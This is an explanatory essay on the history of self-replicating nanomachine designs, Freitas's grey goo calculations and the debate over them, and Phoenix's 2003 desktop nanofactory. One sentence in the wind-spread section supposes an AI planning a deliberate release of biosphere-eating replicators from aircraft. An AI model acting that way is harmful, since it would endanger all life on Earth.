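The designs differ most in energy use. Freitas and Merkle calculate that their assembler would use at least 3.8 × 10¹² joules for each kilogram it made. That is about a million kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $100,000. Only about a thousandth of one per cent of the energy would form bonds. Drexler's factory loses about 1.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, roughly a million times less. Much of this gap comes from comparing a deliberately crude first machine with a mature one, and Freitas and Merkle expect later assemblers to do better. But driving machinery by squeezing the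 liquid around it also wastes energy, and a fixed machine can use a shaft or a wire instead.

Specialisation also favours the factory. J. Storrs Hall (1999), in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, describes a replicator by the number of operations needed to build it, *s*, the number of working units in it, *n*, and the number of operations that each unit completes in a second, *a*. The time needed for a copy is then

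*g* = *s* / (*n* × *a*).

Adding a second all-purpose arm doubles *n*, but if it also doubles the machine's complexity, *s* doubles too and copying is no faster. Units that do only one job, such as mills, can be both simpler and faster. If they halve *s* and double *a*, copying takes a quarter of the time, as long as they all stay busy. A lone assembler can't fully use this advantage because its few arms must do everything.

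Cooling is the main exception, because the surrounding liquid cools a floating assembler without extra machinery. The liquid also delivers the feedstock, so the devices need no frame, as in the 1986 picture. These are good reasons to start with a floating machine. Freitas and Merkle meant theirs as an entry-level device, simple enough for engineers to build with the limited tools available before any assembler exists. The first one could then make the rest. Drexler's minimal assembler is a similar step toward his factory.

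### Floating freely and living freely

Both floating assemblers use the broadcast architecture, with pressure pulses as the signal. In the Merkle-Freitas design, the pulses move a piston that pulls a flexible molecular ribbon past a row of controls. Pulses between two and three atmospheres move the ribbon forward and turn each control it passes. Pulses between one and two atmospheres move it back without turning anything. Full swings between one and three atmospheres turn the same control repeatedly. With these three patterns, the operator can choose any joint in either manipulator and move it as far as necessary. The same pulses also supply the power.

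Freitas compares this with a living cell, whose nucleus sends millions of ribosomes RNA instructions for what to build. The signal also controls when a new assembler starts. A daughter device leaves its parent with its piston locked and begins work only after the operator slowly raises the pressure to four atmospheres.

One signal can run any number of identical devices, which makes the method cheap, but they all have to do the same thing at the same time, so none can react to what is around it. A device couldn't search for food, for example, because searching means turning one way when there is food on the left and another way when there isn't. An outside computer also controlled Zyvex's anchored manipulators. The company called the process exponential assembly and avoided the word "self-replication", partly so that people wouldn't confuse it with life.

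A free-floating machine can still depend on supplies. The Merkle-Freitas assembler is microscopic, drifts in a liquid and copies itself, which matches the popular picture of a dangerous replicator in nearly every visible respect. But it couldn't copy itself in a pond, where it would have no acetylene, vitamins, power or instructions. Merkle argued in the 1990s that this dependence suits manufacturing. A medical device doesn't need to copy itself inside a patient, and it can be simpler and better at its job if a separate machine makes it somewhere more convenient.

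Freitas later described how someone might undo this separation. In a 2006 essay, he imagined home nanofactories that run on piped acetylene or propane, and a householder who instead makes acetylene from water and the carbon dioxide in the air. The combined equipment would turn air into diamond. Freitas thought it would be "fairly trivial" to shrink the acetylene plant to about a micrometre. Joined to an acetylene-fed assembler like those he had already published, it would form a free-range replicator that feeds on air. He expected governments to ban such equipment outside closely monitored facilities.

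The warning is right that an assembler's dependence on acetylene is specific to one design and could be changed, but its claim that the change would be "fairly trivial" is much harder to accept. Nobody had designed the miniature acetylene plant, and it would supply only one of the things the published assembler gets from outside. The new machine would also need its own source of energy, a computer with a full set of instructions, a supply of silicon and tin, and some way to work without a bath of clean octane. Bacteria do the equivalent at that size, so it isn't impossible, but someone would have to set out to build such a machine.

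## 2000: what a machine feeding on the living world would need

The grey goo warning reached a much wider public when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the future doesn't need us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. The essay expanded a short talk from October 1999, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000).

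According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), Joy worried most about destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these fields more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction because nobody would need a huge research facility to misuse them. He told an interviewer, Casey Walker, that releasing something that can copy itself may do harm far beyond the scale of the original act. In his essay, he suggested that society might have to give up certain technologies and check that everyone had done so, as it tries to do with biological weapons.

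*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a reply to Joy, argued that every replicator depends on its surroundings, so people can limit it by changing those surroundings. It quoted Merkle's remark that artificial replicators "function in carefully controlled artificial environments". That was true of the designs of the time, but Joy feared a machine that no longer needed such environments. How fast such a machine could spread depends on physics and chemistry, and Freitas, then at Zyvex, tried to work out the answer in the same month that Joy's essay appeared.

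Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of Freitas's paper, recalled in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000) that Freitas had urged the Foresight Institute to say nothing about Joy until there were numbers to discuss. The online magazine Edge described the paper as a reply to Joy and reported that it had gone to the officials in charge of President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative.

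Freitas estimated how fast any machine that eats living things could convert the biosphere, though his paper doesn't contain a design for one. He named this process global ecophagy, or the eating of ecosystems. He took the smallest plausible replicator to have about 70 million atoms, including two of Drexler's manipulator arms and a simple computer, and assumed it could copy itself in 100 seconds. Two arms each placing a million atoms a second would need 35 seconds, leaving about a minute to find food, take it apart and purify the pieces. That is a very generous assumption, because the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves and can digest only certain foods.

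If nothing slowed them, the descendants of one such replicator would use up the living world in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. Most of the paper is about what would slow them.

### Energy: why living things are at more risk than rock

A machine operating in the wild has to get energy from its surroundings, and rock supplies almost none. Freitas calculated that natural radioactivity in the Earth's crust releases about 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre. Nanomachine designs typically need between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre of machinery. Even at the bottom of that range, one cubic metre of machines would need all the radioactive energy from about a thousand cubic kilometres of rock. Underground heat could supply perhaps ten times as much power as radioactivity, which is still far too little.

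Freitas estimated that carbonate rocks such as limestone contain about 10¹⁹ kilograms of carbon, nearly 10,000 times as much as all living things. But carbon makes up only about 320 parts per million of the crust, compared with 230,000 parts per million of living tissue. The carbon in limestone is also useless as fuel because it has already combined with oxygen, so a machine would have to use energy to extract it.

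Living matter supplies both carbon and energy. Freitas wrote that replicators would treat it as "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy". The average square metre of land carries about ten kilograms of it, which could yield around 10⁸ joules. That is at least ten times the energy of the visible sunlight falling on the same area in an eight-hour day. The machines would not run out of oxygen, because burning the whole biosphere would use only about 0.5 per cent of what is in the atmosphere.

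He estimated the total mass of living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which about 23 per cent is carbon. Machines made mostly of carbon could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms before the carbon ran out.

Rock at the surface is an exception, because machines there could run on sunlight. In a scenario that Freitas called grey lichens, machines built from silicon, aluminium, iron and other common elements would spread over bare ground. If they covered all the land and captured 30 per cent of strong visible sunlight for eight hours a day, they would still need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. By then they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents. Only the slowness of the process would protect the surface, though deeper rock would be safe.

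The seabed is a harder case. Frozen methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide hold well over ten times as much carbon as the living world, but combining the two gases to make solid carbon and water would release only 0.5 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Freitas assumed elsewhere that a machine would lose about 100 megajoules for each kilogram it built, or 200 times as much. To burn the methane fully, the machine would need oxygen, which Freitas suggested it might carry down from the surface in tiny pressurised tanks.

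The easiest food for a simple replicator might be something people have made. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk came from machines with a single behaviour that lived on one uniform, energy-rich material. His main example was the rubber in tyres and the tar in asphalt. Vehicles carry tyres along roads all over the world, so the food would also spread the machines. He put the world's road asphalt at 3 × 10¹³ kilograms, equal to 0.6 per cent of the mass of living things. A machine that ate only asphalt would be much easier to design than an omnivorous one, because its food would vary much less. But it would still have to break the tar down, and it couldn't eat plants.

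### Elements: the shortage of sulphur

Nanomachine designs also contain elements that are scarce in nature. Freitas compared three published designs with the Earth's crust and with the human body, which he took as typical of living things. For each element, he divided its share in the design by its share in the richer source. The result is the factor by which collecting that element would slow copying.

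| Element | Share of the designs, by weight | Human body | Earth's crust | Copying slows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20–58% | 22.9% | 0.03% | 1–3 |
| Silicon | 4–53% | 0.03% | 27.7% | 1–2 |
| Nitrogen | 4–25% | 1.3% | 0.005% | 3–19 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | up to 13 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.004% | 0.03% | up to 26 |
| Sulphur | 4–8% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 19–41 |

Sulphur is the worst case. The most sulphur-rich design contains 7.98 per cent sulphur, about 41 times the body's 0.197 per cent, so copying would take 4,100 seconds instead of 100.

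Even so, a population that doubles every 68 minutes grows from one machine to billions of kilograms in less than a week. The total supply of sulphur is a bigger obstacle. On Freitas's figures, all living things contain about 10¹³ kilograms of it, enough for only a tenth to a quarter of the machines that their carbon would allow. To make more, the machines would have to dig for sulphur in the soil.

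The three designs were for a motion controller, a gas pump and a gear, not a replicator, and their designers had no reason to avoid sulphur. Two of the designs contain no fluorine and one contains no phosphorus, so designers have some choice of elements. Freitas expected that careful design could overcome most shortages. The floating Merkle-Freitas assembler supports this, since it needs only traces of elements other than carbon and hydrogen.

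More than 91 per cent of the motion controller's weight is carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas considered a replicator made entirely of these four elements, which he thought very difficult but possible in theory. It could live on air and sunlight, like the air-fed machine he returned to in 2006. Each machine would be about half a micrometre across, and most of its bulk would be a graphite shield against ultraviolet light. If such machines started out evenly spread around the world, they could block out the Sun in two days. Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, questioned whether anyone could build a replicator from those four elements alone. He pointed out that most of the larger designs used some heavier atoms, and the proposed methods of building them often did too.

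### How fast the machines could spread

Once the machines have used up everything around them, copying quickly is of little use unless they can reach new material. Freitas assumed that they would travel on the wind at about ten metres a second. From a single starting point, they would need about 30 days to reach the whole planet. Starting from 100 evenly spaced points would cut this to three days, and 10,000 points to six hours.

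An accidental release would normally begin in one place, and the wind would take about a month to spread the machines, however fast they could copy themselves. A person or an AI that planned the release could avoid most of this delay by scattering machines from aircraft.

The living world would also grow back. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of it each year to outpace new growth. Machines that worked more slowly might never finish.

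### Heat: the calculation behind the 20 months

The most important limit in the paper is heat. Machines that break and form chemical bonds give off heat, and if too many work at once, they warm the planet until their food burns or boils away. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer.

Freitas expressed this as a balance. At a surface temperature of *T* kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), his simplified Earth radiates 2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ watts. It also receives 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts from the Sun, and has to radiate that too. The machines can use whatever capacity is left. If their last doubling produces *E* joules of heat, the shortest time it can take is

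*t* = *E* / (2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds.

The last doubling matters most because it makes as many machines as all the earlier doublings together. At 281 kelvin (8 °C), the two terms in the bracket are equal, so the formula allows no extra heat and the time is infinite. This is the temperature of the simplified Earth before the machines arrive. It is several degrees colder than the real Earth, mainly because the formula ignores greenhouse gases.

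Suppose the machines warm the surface to 300 kelvin (27 °C) and release 100 megajoules as heat for each kilogram built. The fourth power of 300 is 8.1 × 10⁹, so the Earth radiates about 2.27 × 10¹⁷ watts. Subtracting the Sun's share leaves 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts for the machines, or about 5,000 times the power that humanity was generating in 2000. Freitas's table gives 10⁷ seconds, nearly four months, for the last doubling. In that time the machines would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 megajoules for each of 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.

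Once the population is large enough to reach the heat limit, each doubling has to take twice as long as the one before. The last doubling takes *t*, the one before it half of *t*, the one before that a quarter of *t*, and so on, for a total of about 2*t*. At 300 kelvin the total is 2 × 10⁷ seconds, which is Freitas's seven-month scenario. The machines reach the limit when they weigh only 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things. They still have 17 doublings to go, so the planet would be noticeably hotter while nearly all of the biosphere was intact.

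The 20-month scenario comes from the same table, at 285 kelvin. That is 4 degrees above the starting point, and Freitas put it near the threshold at which climatologists would notice at once. The table gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, for the last doubling alone. This isn't directly comparable with the seven-month figure, which covers the whole period during which heat limits the machines. Measured over that whole period, the slower scenario would take more than three years.

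### Which mass belongs in the formula

A more serious problem is that 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms is the mass of the entire living world, and Freitas describes the last doubling as using up the remaining half of it. Only 23 per cent of that half is carbon, and he defines the 100 megajoules as the loss per kilogram of finished machine. On his assumptions, the last doubling makes about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of machines and releases roughly a ninth of the heat given in the table.

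His energy figures support the same conclusion. He estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat assumed in the table for the last doubling alone. Sunlight couldn't make up the difference, because the formula already includes all of it.

Freitas may have used the whole biomass to set an upper limit on the heat. But that also gives an upper limit on the time, and anyone planning a defence needs to know the shortest time they might have. The next table shows the difference and includes machines that lose only 10 megajoules per kilogram, which became the main point of dispute.

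| Heat lost per kilogram of machine | Surface temperature | Last doubling, using the whole biomass | Last doubling, counting only the new machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 285 K (4 °C warmer) | about 20 months | about 2 months |
| 100 MJ | 300 K (19 °C warmer) | about 4 months | 13 days |
| 10 MJ | 285 K | about 2 months | 1 week |
| 10 MJ | 300 K | 12 days | just over 1 day |

The whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long in each case.

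The formula also assumes that the heat stays at the surface until it escapes into space. Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether all of that heat would hold the machines back. Freitas calculated that the heat from burning the biosphere would warm the oceans by only about a hundredth of a degree if it mixed into them completely. He answered that the machines would sit on vegetation, surrounded by air, which conducts heat badly. That is reasonable for machines that spread without a plan, but a system that can move its heat into deep water could work faster than the formula allows.

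### Finney's objections and Bradbury's reply

The programmer Hal Finney responded on an internet mailing list on 13 May 2000. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), he thanked Freitas for putting numbers into a debate that had mostly lacked them, then disputed the conclusion that there would be plenty of warning.

Finney began with the 20-month figure, which would apply only if the machines held back to avoid attention. He thought this absurd, since people would notice if New York disappeared, whatever the temperature readings. Machines that don't need to hide can run as hot as they and the biomass they consume can stand. Freitas's table continues to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. At that temperature, the last doubling takes about two weeks at 100 megajoules per kilogram, even when the formula includes the whole biomass. Bradbury agreed that people would notice much sooner, but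 said the paper was meant to set general limits.

Finney's second objection was that 100 megajoules per kilogram is too high. The figure is Drexler's estimate for chemistry that isn't designed to save energy, but anyone designing a replicator limited by heat would have every reason to save it. Finney calculated that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, the time would fall from seven months to about three weeks. The arithmetic is right, because the time is proportional to the heat. If the formula counts only the new machines, the time falls further, from three weeks to less than three days.

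He also pointed out that, according to Freitas, plants already manage 38 megajoules per kilogram, so the paper assumed that nanotechnology would do worse than they do. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the plant figure seems to measure the energy that plants store, while the 100 megajoules measures the energy that machines would waste. The 38 megajoules is for each kilogram of carbon, and it almost exactly matches the energy stored in sugar, which holds 16 megajoules per kilogram and is 40 per cent carbon, or 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon.

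Bradbury replied that the first nanomachines would certainly be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve. He also said he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast, because saving energy means running reactions slowly enough to be nearly reversible.

Published designs support both views, at different stages of development. A machine as wasteful as the floating Merkle-Freitas assembler, at 3.8 million megajoules per kilogram, would have to burn about 200 tonnes of wood to build one kilogram of itself, and could never threaten the biosphere. Drexler's mature factory would lose only about 4 megajoules per kilogram, though it starts from purified feedstock. Bradbury's point about speed is also weaker than it seems, because near the end, heat would force the machines to take days or weeks over each doubling, leaving them plenty of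 time to work efficiently.

There is probably a lower limit as well. Finney mentioned Drexler's theoretical best of 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and thought the biosphere might be gone in minutes at that figure. But sugar contains more energy than the diamond and water it could become. By Freitas's figures, turning a kilogram of sugar into 0.4 kilograms of diamond releases about 3 megajoules, or some 7 megajoules per kilogram of diamond. Better machinery can't avoid releasing that energy, although it might store some of it as fuel. An optimistic but sensible figure for a machine that turns plants into diamond is therefore 10 megajoules per kilogram rather than 0.1.

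Finney's last objection was that the paper treats detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. He noted that one of Freitas's proposed defences would need about 10²¹ microscopic machines to visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year. The machines would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, but would be among the most advanced imaginable. Finney saw a mismatch between these defenders and the attackers, which were less efficient than a leaf.

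The example of the air-fed machines supports him. Freitas thought that ordinary instruments would notice them when they blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, three and a half hours before they blocked all of it. He proposed a planet-wide net of very fine fibres as a defence, launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites. The net would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, but he argued that it could still catch up, because solar-powered machines stop multiplying exponentially once they shade one another. Better dust monitors could give an earlier warning, but all million loads would still have to be ready beforehand.

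Bradbury accepted that defences would need preparation. He thought prepared defences could be deployed in days to weeks, so it hardly mattered whether the warning was seven months or twenty. Without preparation, even twenty months might not be enough. He also thought destruction was much easier than construction, and suggested neutron beams as a weapon. His argument works for warnings measured in months, but not if the machines are efficient and finish within a few days, which the corrected formula allows.

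Much also depends on how the outbreak begins. Bradbury explained on 15 May that he had mainly pictured satellites watching for accidental releases or mutations. These would usually start at a single point, and a satellite passing every few hours or days would see them grow. In another message, he said the finer point was whether the machines had evolved naturally or been designed to avoid detection. If the outbreak is an accident, the month needed to spread on the wind gives real protection. But a designer could release efficient machines at many points, or have them multiply quietly before doing any damage, a strategy that Freitas analysed separately.

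Freitas thought an accident very unlikely. A machine that could feed on the living world would have to meet so many exacting requirements, he argued, that it could come only from a long, deliberate effort or from experiments that let artificial life evolve in physical hardware. He therefore recommended an immediate international ban on building machines that forage for themselves, along with constant infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface and long-term research into defences. The proposed ban was much narrower than the relinquishment Joy had in mind. It exempted computer simulations, and Freitas pointed to replicators under broadcast control as a safe alternative.

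## 2003: a desktop factory worked out in numbers

Drexler's 1992 factory chapter gives a mass, a volume and a copying time, but it doesn't describe the robots that join the larger blocks or explain how anyone would control them. Merkle's simpler layout has no power budget. In 2003 Chris Phoenix tried to fill these gaps with "Design of a Primitive Nanofactory", an 84-page paper. Treder, in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, called it the most comprehensive study of nanofactory architecture so far. (He was announcing his own organisation's work. He and Phoenix had founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a non-profit, in December 2002.)

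Phoenix had a political reason for writing it. He told Rocky Rawstern in *All About Bootstrapping* (2003) that many people believed engineers would need decades to get from the first working fabricator to useful products. He thought it might take about three months, which would leave governments no time to write rules afterwards.

He deliberately kept the design crude. Every fabricator is a small programmable robot, loosely based on an assembler that Merkle outlined in 1999. He avoided mills because each station in a mill performs only one operation, and nobody knew how many stations a factory would need to make all its own parts. The robots are slower than mills and waste more energy, but robots of a single design can make everything.

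### From one fabricator to a four-kilogram block

Each fabricator is about 200 nanometres across and makes one block of roughly its own size per production cycle. A block that size can hold something useful, such as a mechanical processor comparable to Intel's early 8086 chip. It is also small enough to be built within hours and to have a good chance of avoiding radiation damage. A solid diamond block of this size contains about 1.4 billion atoms, though many blocks would be partly hollow.

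The fabricators sit edge to edge and form a wall. Coolant carrying dissolved feedstock flows along one side, and finished blocks come out on the other, in a clean space at very low pressure. There a tiny crane pushes eight blocks together into one 400 nanometres wide. Ridges on the block faces slide between one another, spread apart and lock, so the joint needs no glue or new chemical bonds. Phoenix estimated that the joint would have about half to two-thirds the strength of solid diamond, depending on the height of the ridges.

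Natural radiation would constantly destroy fabricators. Phoenix used Drexler's estimate that a single fabricator has a 0.024 per cent chance of damage in a year. The factory has 1.4 × 10¹⁷ fabricators at work, so it would lose about a million every second.

He dealt with this by adding spares at the smallest scales. Fabricators work in squares of nine, of which only eight are needed. Nine of these squares form a larger square, again with one to spare, and the pattern repeats for four levels in all. A wall therefore has 9⁴, or 6,561, fabricators and needs only 8⁴, or 4,096. Two such walls face each other in a production module, a box about 16 micrometres wide with a computer built into one side. The module has 13,122 fabricators, including 4,930 spares, and makes two blocks 3.2 micrometres wide in each cycle. Phoenix calculated that even if radiation did ten times the expected damage, the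 chance of losing the whole factory in a year would be about one in 100,000.

Above this level the design has no spares, because larger machinery can survive a hit. The modules are stacked on both sides of a tube, where bigger cranes join their blocks and pass them on. Stacks of stacks surround larger tubes, and so on up to the full machine, which contains about 18 trillion modules and 160,000 kilometres of tube. Each stage doubles the width of the block, and after 19 doublings it is

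200 nanometres × 2¹⁹ ≈ 10.5 centimetres.

A solid diamond cube of that size weighs about 4 kilograms, and the factory could make one every three hours.

The last few pieces are joined inside a balloon of neon or argon attached to the outlet. The balloon keeps air out of the factory and has to be replaced for each new product. Once joined, the product can unfold like a pop-up book, so it can end up larger than the factory.

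### Power, weight and instructions

Phoenix measured energy use in zeptojoules (1 zJ is 10⁻²¹ joules). For each atom placed, he thought a fabricator could keep friction to about 4,000 zJ, and chemistry and computing to about 1,000 zJ each. These figures were partly engineering choices and partly guesses about a fabricator that hadn't been designed, so he used a conservative round number of 10,000 zJ instead of relying on their sum.

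The power figure follows directly. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so it costs

10⁻¹⁷ joules × 5 × 10²⁵ = 5 × 10⁸ joules, or about 140 kilowatt-hours.

Making four kilograms takes 560 kilowatt-hours. Over three hours, that averages 187 kilowatts, which Phoenix rounded to 200. Nearly all of it ends up as heat in a machine the size of a small table, about as much heat as a hundred two-kilowatt room heaters give off.

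The figure is about 130 times Drexler's for his mature factory and less than 1/7,000 of the figure for the floating Merkle-Freitas assembler. The second comparison is a better guide to what a fixed frame can save, because both machines are meant to be early and crude. The floating device holds its position with spring-loaded ratchets, which waste energy with each click. In Phoenix's factory, a computer already has the position of every part, so pins can slide in and out of holes to hold the parts, and the energy in the motion can be recovered.

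The factory needs a little under two litres a second of Drexler's ice-filled coolant to remove 200 kilowatts of heat. The channels next to the fabricators are only a micrometre wide, and forcing liquid through a long, thin channel takes high pressure. Phoenix therefore divided the factory into eight separately cooled slabs, which lowers the pressure to about six atmospheres. He expected a kilogram of product to take less than 250 kilowatt-hours, including refrigeration, or under $20 of electricity at 2003 prices. He suggested running the factory more slowly at home.

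The machinery itself is very light:

| Part | Mass |
|---|---|
| Fabricators and computers | 7 kg |
| Interior walls | 1 kg |
| Cranes | 1 kg |
| Bracing for the cooling channels | 0.28 kg |
| Outer shell | 0.08 kg |
| Total | about 9.4 kg |

All this fills about half a cubic metre, most of it empty space or coolant. Freitas and Merkle note in their summary of the design that the weight leaves out the coolant. Phoenix allowed for 0.23 cubic metres of it. That would weigh about 150 kilograms if the liquid were only two-thirds as dense as water. The refrigeration plant and the power supply are extra.

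The factory also needs a file that describes the product. Phoenix allowed 50 bytes of instructions for each atom, so a complete list for a four-kilogram object would take about 10²⁸ bytes. The file can be far shorter because products contain many identical blocks. It defines a few kinds of block, then gives the regions that each kind fills. One complicated block might take up to 70 gigabytes, while a plain diamond block takes very little. Phoenix's worst case for a file describing the whole factory was a terabyte, and he thought 100 gigabytes more reasonable.

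A central computer sends the entire file to every module in every cycle. Each module works out its position in the product and keeps only the instructions it needs. Sending a terabyte in three hours requires about 0.7 gigabits a second, which six rods sliding back and forth could carry. This would use about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, or 0.1% of the factory's energy use.

### Making a second factory

A factory that weighs a little over nine kilograms and makes four kilograms per cycle needs three cycles to produce its own weight. Phoenix gave two or three cycles, plus one more to replace blocks damaged by radiation during construction. Duplication therefore takes three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. His overview gives a more cautious "as little as fifteen hours", while Freitas and Merkle give twelve.

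The new factory is far too big to come out of the old one at full size, so Phoenix proposed building it collapsed flat, as a package of about 3.5 litres that then unfolds.

All the numbers in this section depend on the three-hour cycle. Phoenix derived it from Merkle's 1999 assembler, which would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms because pressure pulses in the surrounding liquid control it. Merkle had calculated that the mechanism inside could work ten times faster, so without the liquid the time would fall to about three hours, or nearly four for a solid block of 1.4 billion atoms. Merkle also told Phoenix that a further tenfold increase in speed "should work if you're careful", but Phoenix thought that might be too aggressive. He called the three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible", since nobody had designed the fabricator in detail.

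The next table shows what happens if the cycle is shorter or longer. It assumes the energy per atom stays constant, which understates the energy used in the fastest case, because faster machinery loses more to friction.

| Length of cycle | Basis | Heat | One duplicate | Growth from one fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Merkle's optimistic speed | 2,200 kW | 45–60 minutes | about 3 days |
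| 3 hours | Phoenix's working figure | 190 kW | 9–12 hours | 31–38 days |
| 39 hours | Merkle's 1999 speed, solid block | 14 kW | 5–6½ days | 13–16 months |

The need for cooling makes the first row unlikely for a machine of this size, but even in the last row, the factory copies itself in a week.

### From one fabricator to a full factory

The right-hand column covers bootstrapping, the process of getting from the first fabricator, which would be invisible under an ordinary microscope, to a machine with more than 10¹⁷ of them. Phoenix proposed doing this through a long series of devices, each with twice the capacity of the one before.

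He imagined researchers powering the first device by touching carbon nanotubes to pads on its surface, and feeding it through two hollow glass needles about 30 nanometres wide. The device would build two copies inside its casing and fasten them together side by side. That pair would then make a set of four, and so on. These early devices would be simple enough to double in two cycles. After 12 doublings, or 24 cycles, there would be a sheet of 4,096 fabricators, which could make a production module in three more cycles.

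Going from one module to 18 trillion takes a further 44 doublings. Each doubling takes at least five cycles, because the devices now contain spares, computers and walls as well as fabricators. That adds at least 220 cycles, bringing the total to about 250. Phoenix gave a range of 250 to 300 cycles, or up to about 40 days at three hours a cycle.

The 40-day figure covers only manufacturing time and depends on all of the roughly 60 devices working at the first attempt. If each one needed a week of debugging, the process would take well over a year. Phoenix reasonably answered that most of the later devices repeat the same layout at twice the size, so they should need little new engineering, and that the designers could prepare them in simulation before the first fabricator existed. A Foresight Institute post on growing from one manufacturing system to the next also places the difficulty in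 design, treating the availability of designs for each successive system as the most important constraint.

In his interview with Rawstern, Phoenix guessed that a crash programme could develop a fabricator in four or five years. He expected someone to build a nanofactory before 2015. Nobody has built even a fabricator, so his estimate for the step from fabricator to nanofactory remains untested.

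### What Phoenix took for granted

The fabricator is the largest assumption. Phoenix required it to make devices as complex as itself, under digital control, from molecules dissolved in a liquid. He designed neither the fabricator nor its chemistry, though he thought a few reliable reactions would be enough to build diamond in most shapes. He warned that with so many unknowns, any numbers "must be viewed with suspicion".

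Merkle's assembler has a wall of 25 million atoms, and a single mistake in it could let in contaminants that ruin the work inside. Phoenix therefore concluded that the error rate would have to be better than one in 25 million, and probably closer to one in a billion. At the success rate that Cowie and colleagues reached in 2026, the chance of getting even 200 operations in a row right is about one in 850,000. A fabricator could repeat an operation that often fails if the failures do no damage, but it would have no sensors to detect errors.

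Phoenix also left the question of feedstock open. He noted that very pure, complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars a gram, and that the factory's products would be cheap "if a cheap feedstock can be found". He saw some reason for optimism, because a fabricator would sort its own molecules and so wouldn't need a perfectly pure supply, and a working factory could build compact chemical plants to make more feedstock. But he put off the question of cost until someone had designed a fabricator, and he left feedstock production out of his estimate of how fast factories could spread.

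Later descriptions are more specific. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists natural gas, propane or acetylene as the main input, with small amounts of other simple molecules to supply elements such as oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. It also says the factory needs electricity and cooling from outside. Freitas mentioned bottled gas as an alternative to a piped supply. Phoenix's version would also need inert gas for the balloons and perhaps a few metal atoms for each fabricator, which adds up to micrograms per kilogram.

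### The dispute over supporting machinery

In September 2004 Phoenix defended the design on the online journal selenite0, whose author, whom Phoenix called Karl, had published a critique of it. Karl thought the basic design could work but doubted that it could copy itself or grow as quickly as Phoenix claimed, because it would need so much equipment around it.

Karl had assumed that a factory would plug into the existing electricity grid and give off modest heat. Phoenix replied that a machine drawing 200 kilowatts "will not use a three-prong plug". He said that once people were building thousands of factories they would need new sources of power, such as solar collectors, and that each factory would send its coolant through "a rather large cooling plant", whose mass he admitted he hadn't calculated. Karl answered that this strengthened his case. He argued that a new factory is useless without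 power and cooling, so the time to copy one has to include the time to build the equipment that supplies them. He expected the factory itself to account for only a small part of the total.

Phoenix's own figures support Karl on this. In the 2003 paper, Phoenix expected a lightweight solar collector to take "only a few days" to collect as much energy as was used to make it. A factory running on a set of collectors has only the power they deliver, so it needs the same few days to make a second set. If that takes three days, copying a factory along with its power supply takes about three and a half days, instead of half a day for the factory alone, and the cooling plant would add more. By his figures for desert sunlight, the collectors would cover about 2,000 square metres, or nearly eight tennis courts. Factories that could double in number every week would still spread extremely fast by ordinary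 standards, but most of what they built would be energy equipment, and they would need a great deal of land.

The two also disagreed about faults. Phoenix argued that mechanical breakdowns would be very rare, because they would require either chemical bonds breaking under light loads or a design error that engineers could find and fix. Karl expected trouble from dirt in the feedstock, reactive molecules leaking into the vacuum and fragments breaking off experimental products, and said a reliable system has to cope with errors after they happen. The design copes with radiation damage inside the modules but does much less to handle errors in the larger stages, where Phoenix himself said a badly joined block would probably jam the factory. He relied on the shape of the ridges to prevent that.

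Karl's other objections matter less to the timetable. Phoenix had allowed a few seconds for moving and joining the blocks, but Karl calculated that it would take 23 minutes, even with the cranes working in parallel. That would lengthen a three-hour cycle by about an eighth. Karl also couldn't see how a package of rigid panels could unfold by inflation, as Phoenix suggested, without extra latches, springs and seals. Phoenix had described the folding only in words, so his total doesn't include the weight of any such parts.

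Phoenix admitted that he had forgotten to check whether feedstock would reach the fabricators fast enough. He had since calculated that more than enough would diffuse through the liquid even at low concentrations.

Their last disagreement was about how much a first self-copying factory would change. Phoenix claimed that once an automated system could make the last 1 per cent of its own parts, the cost of each feature would fall at least a thousandfold. Karl thought the first such system would be slow, and its products worse than those of specialised factories that could use whatever materials suited the job. He called it "an existence proof, not a transformative device", and expected a useful version only after a period of learning. Phoenix gave no calculation for his thousandfold drop. Automation could remove most of a factory's labour cost, but the owner would still have to pay for feedstock,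 electricity and cooling, and nobody in 2003 could price the feedstock.

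## 2004: Phoenix and Drexler argue that dangerous replicators are unnecessary

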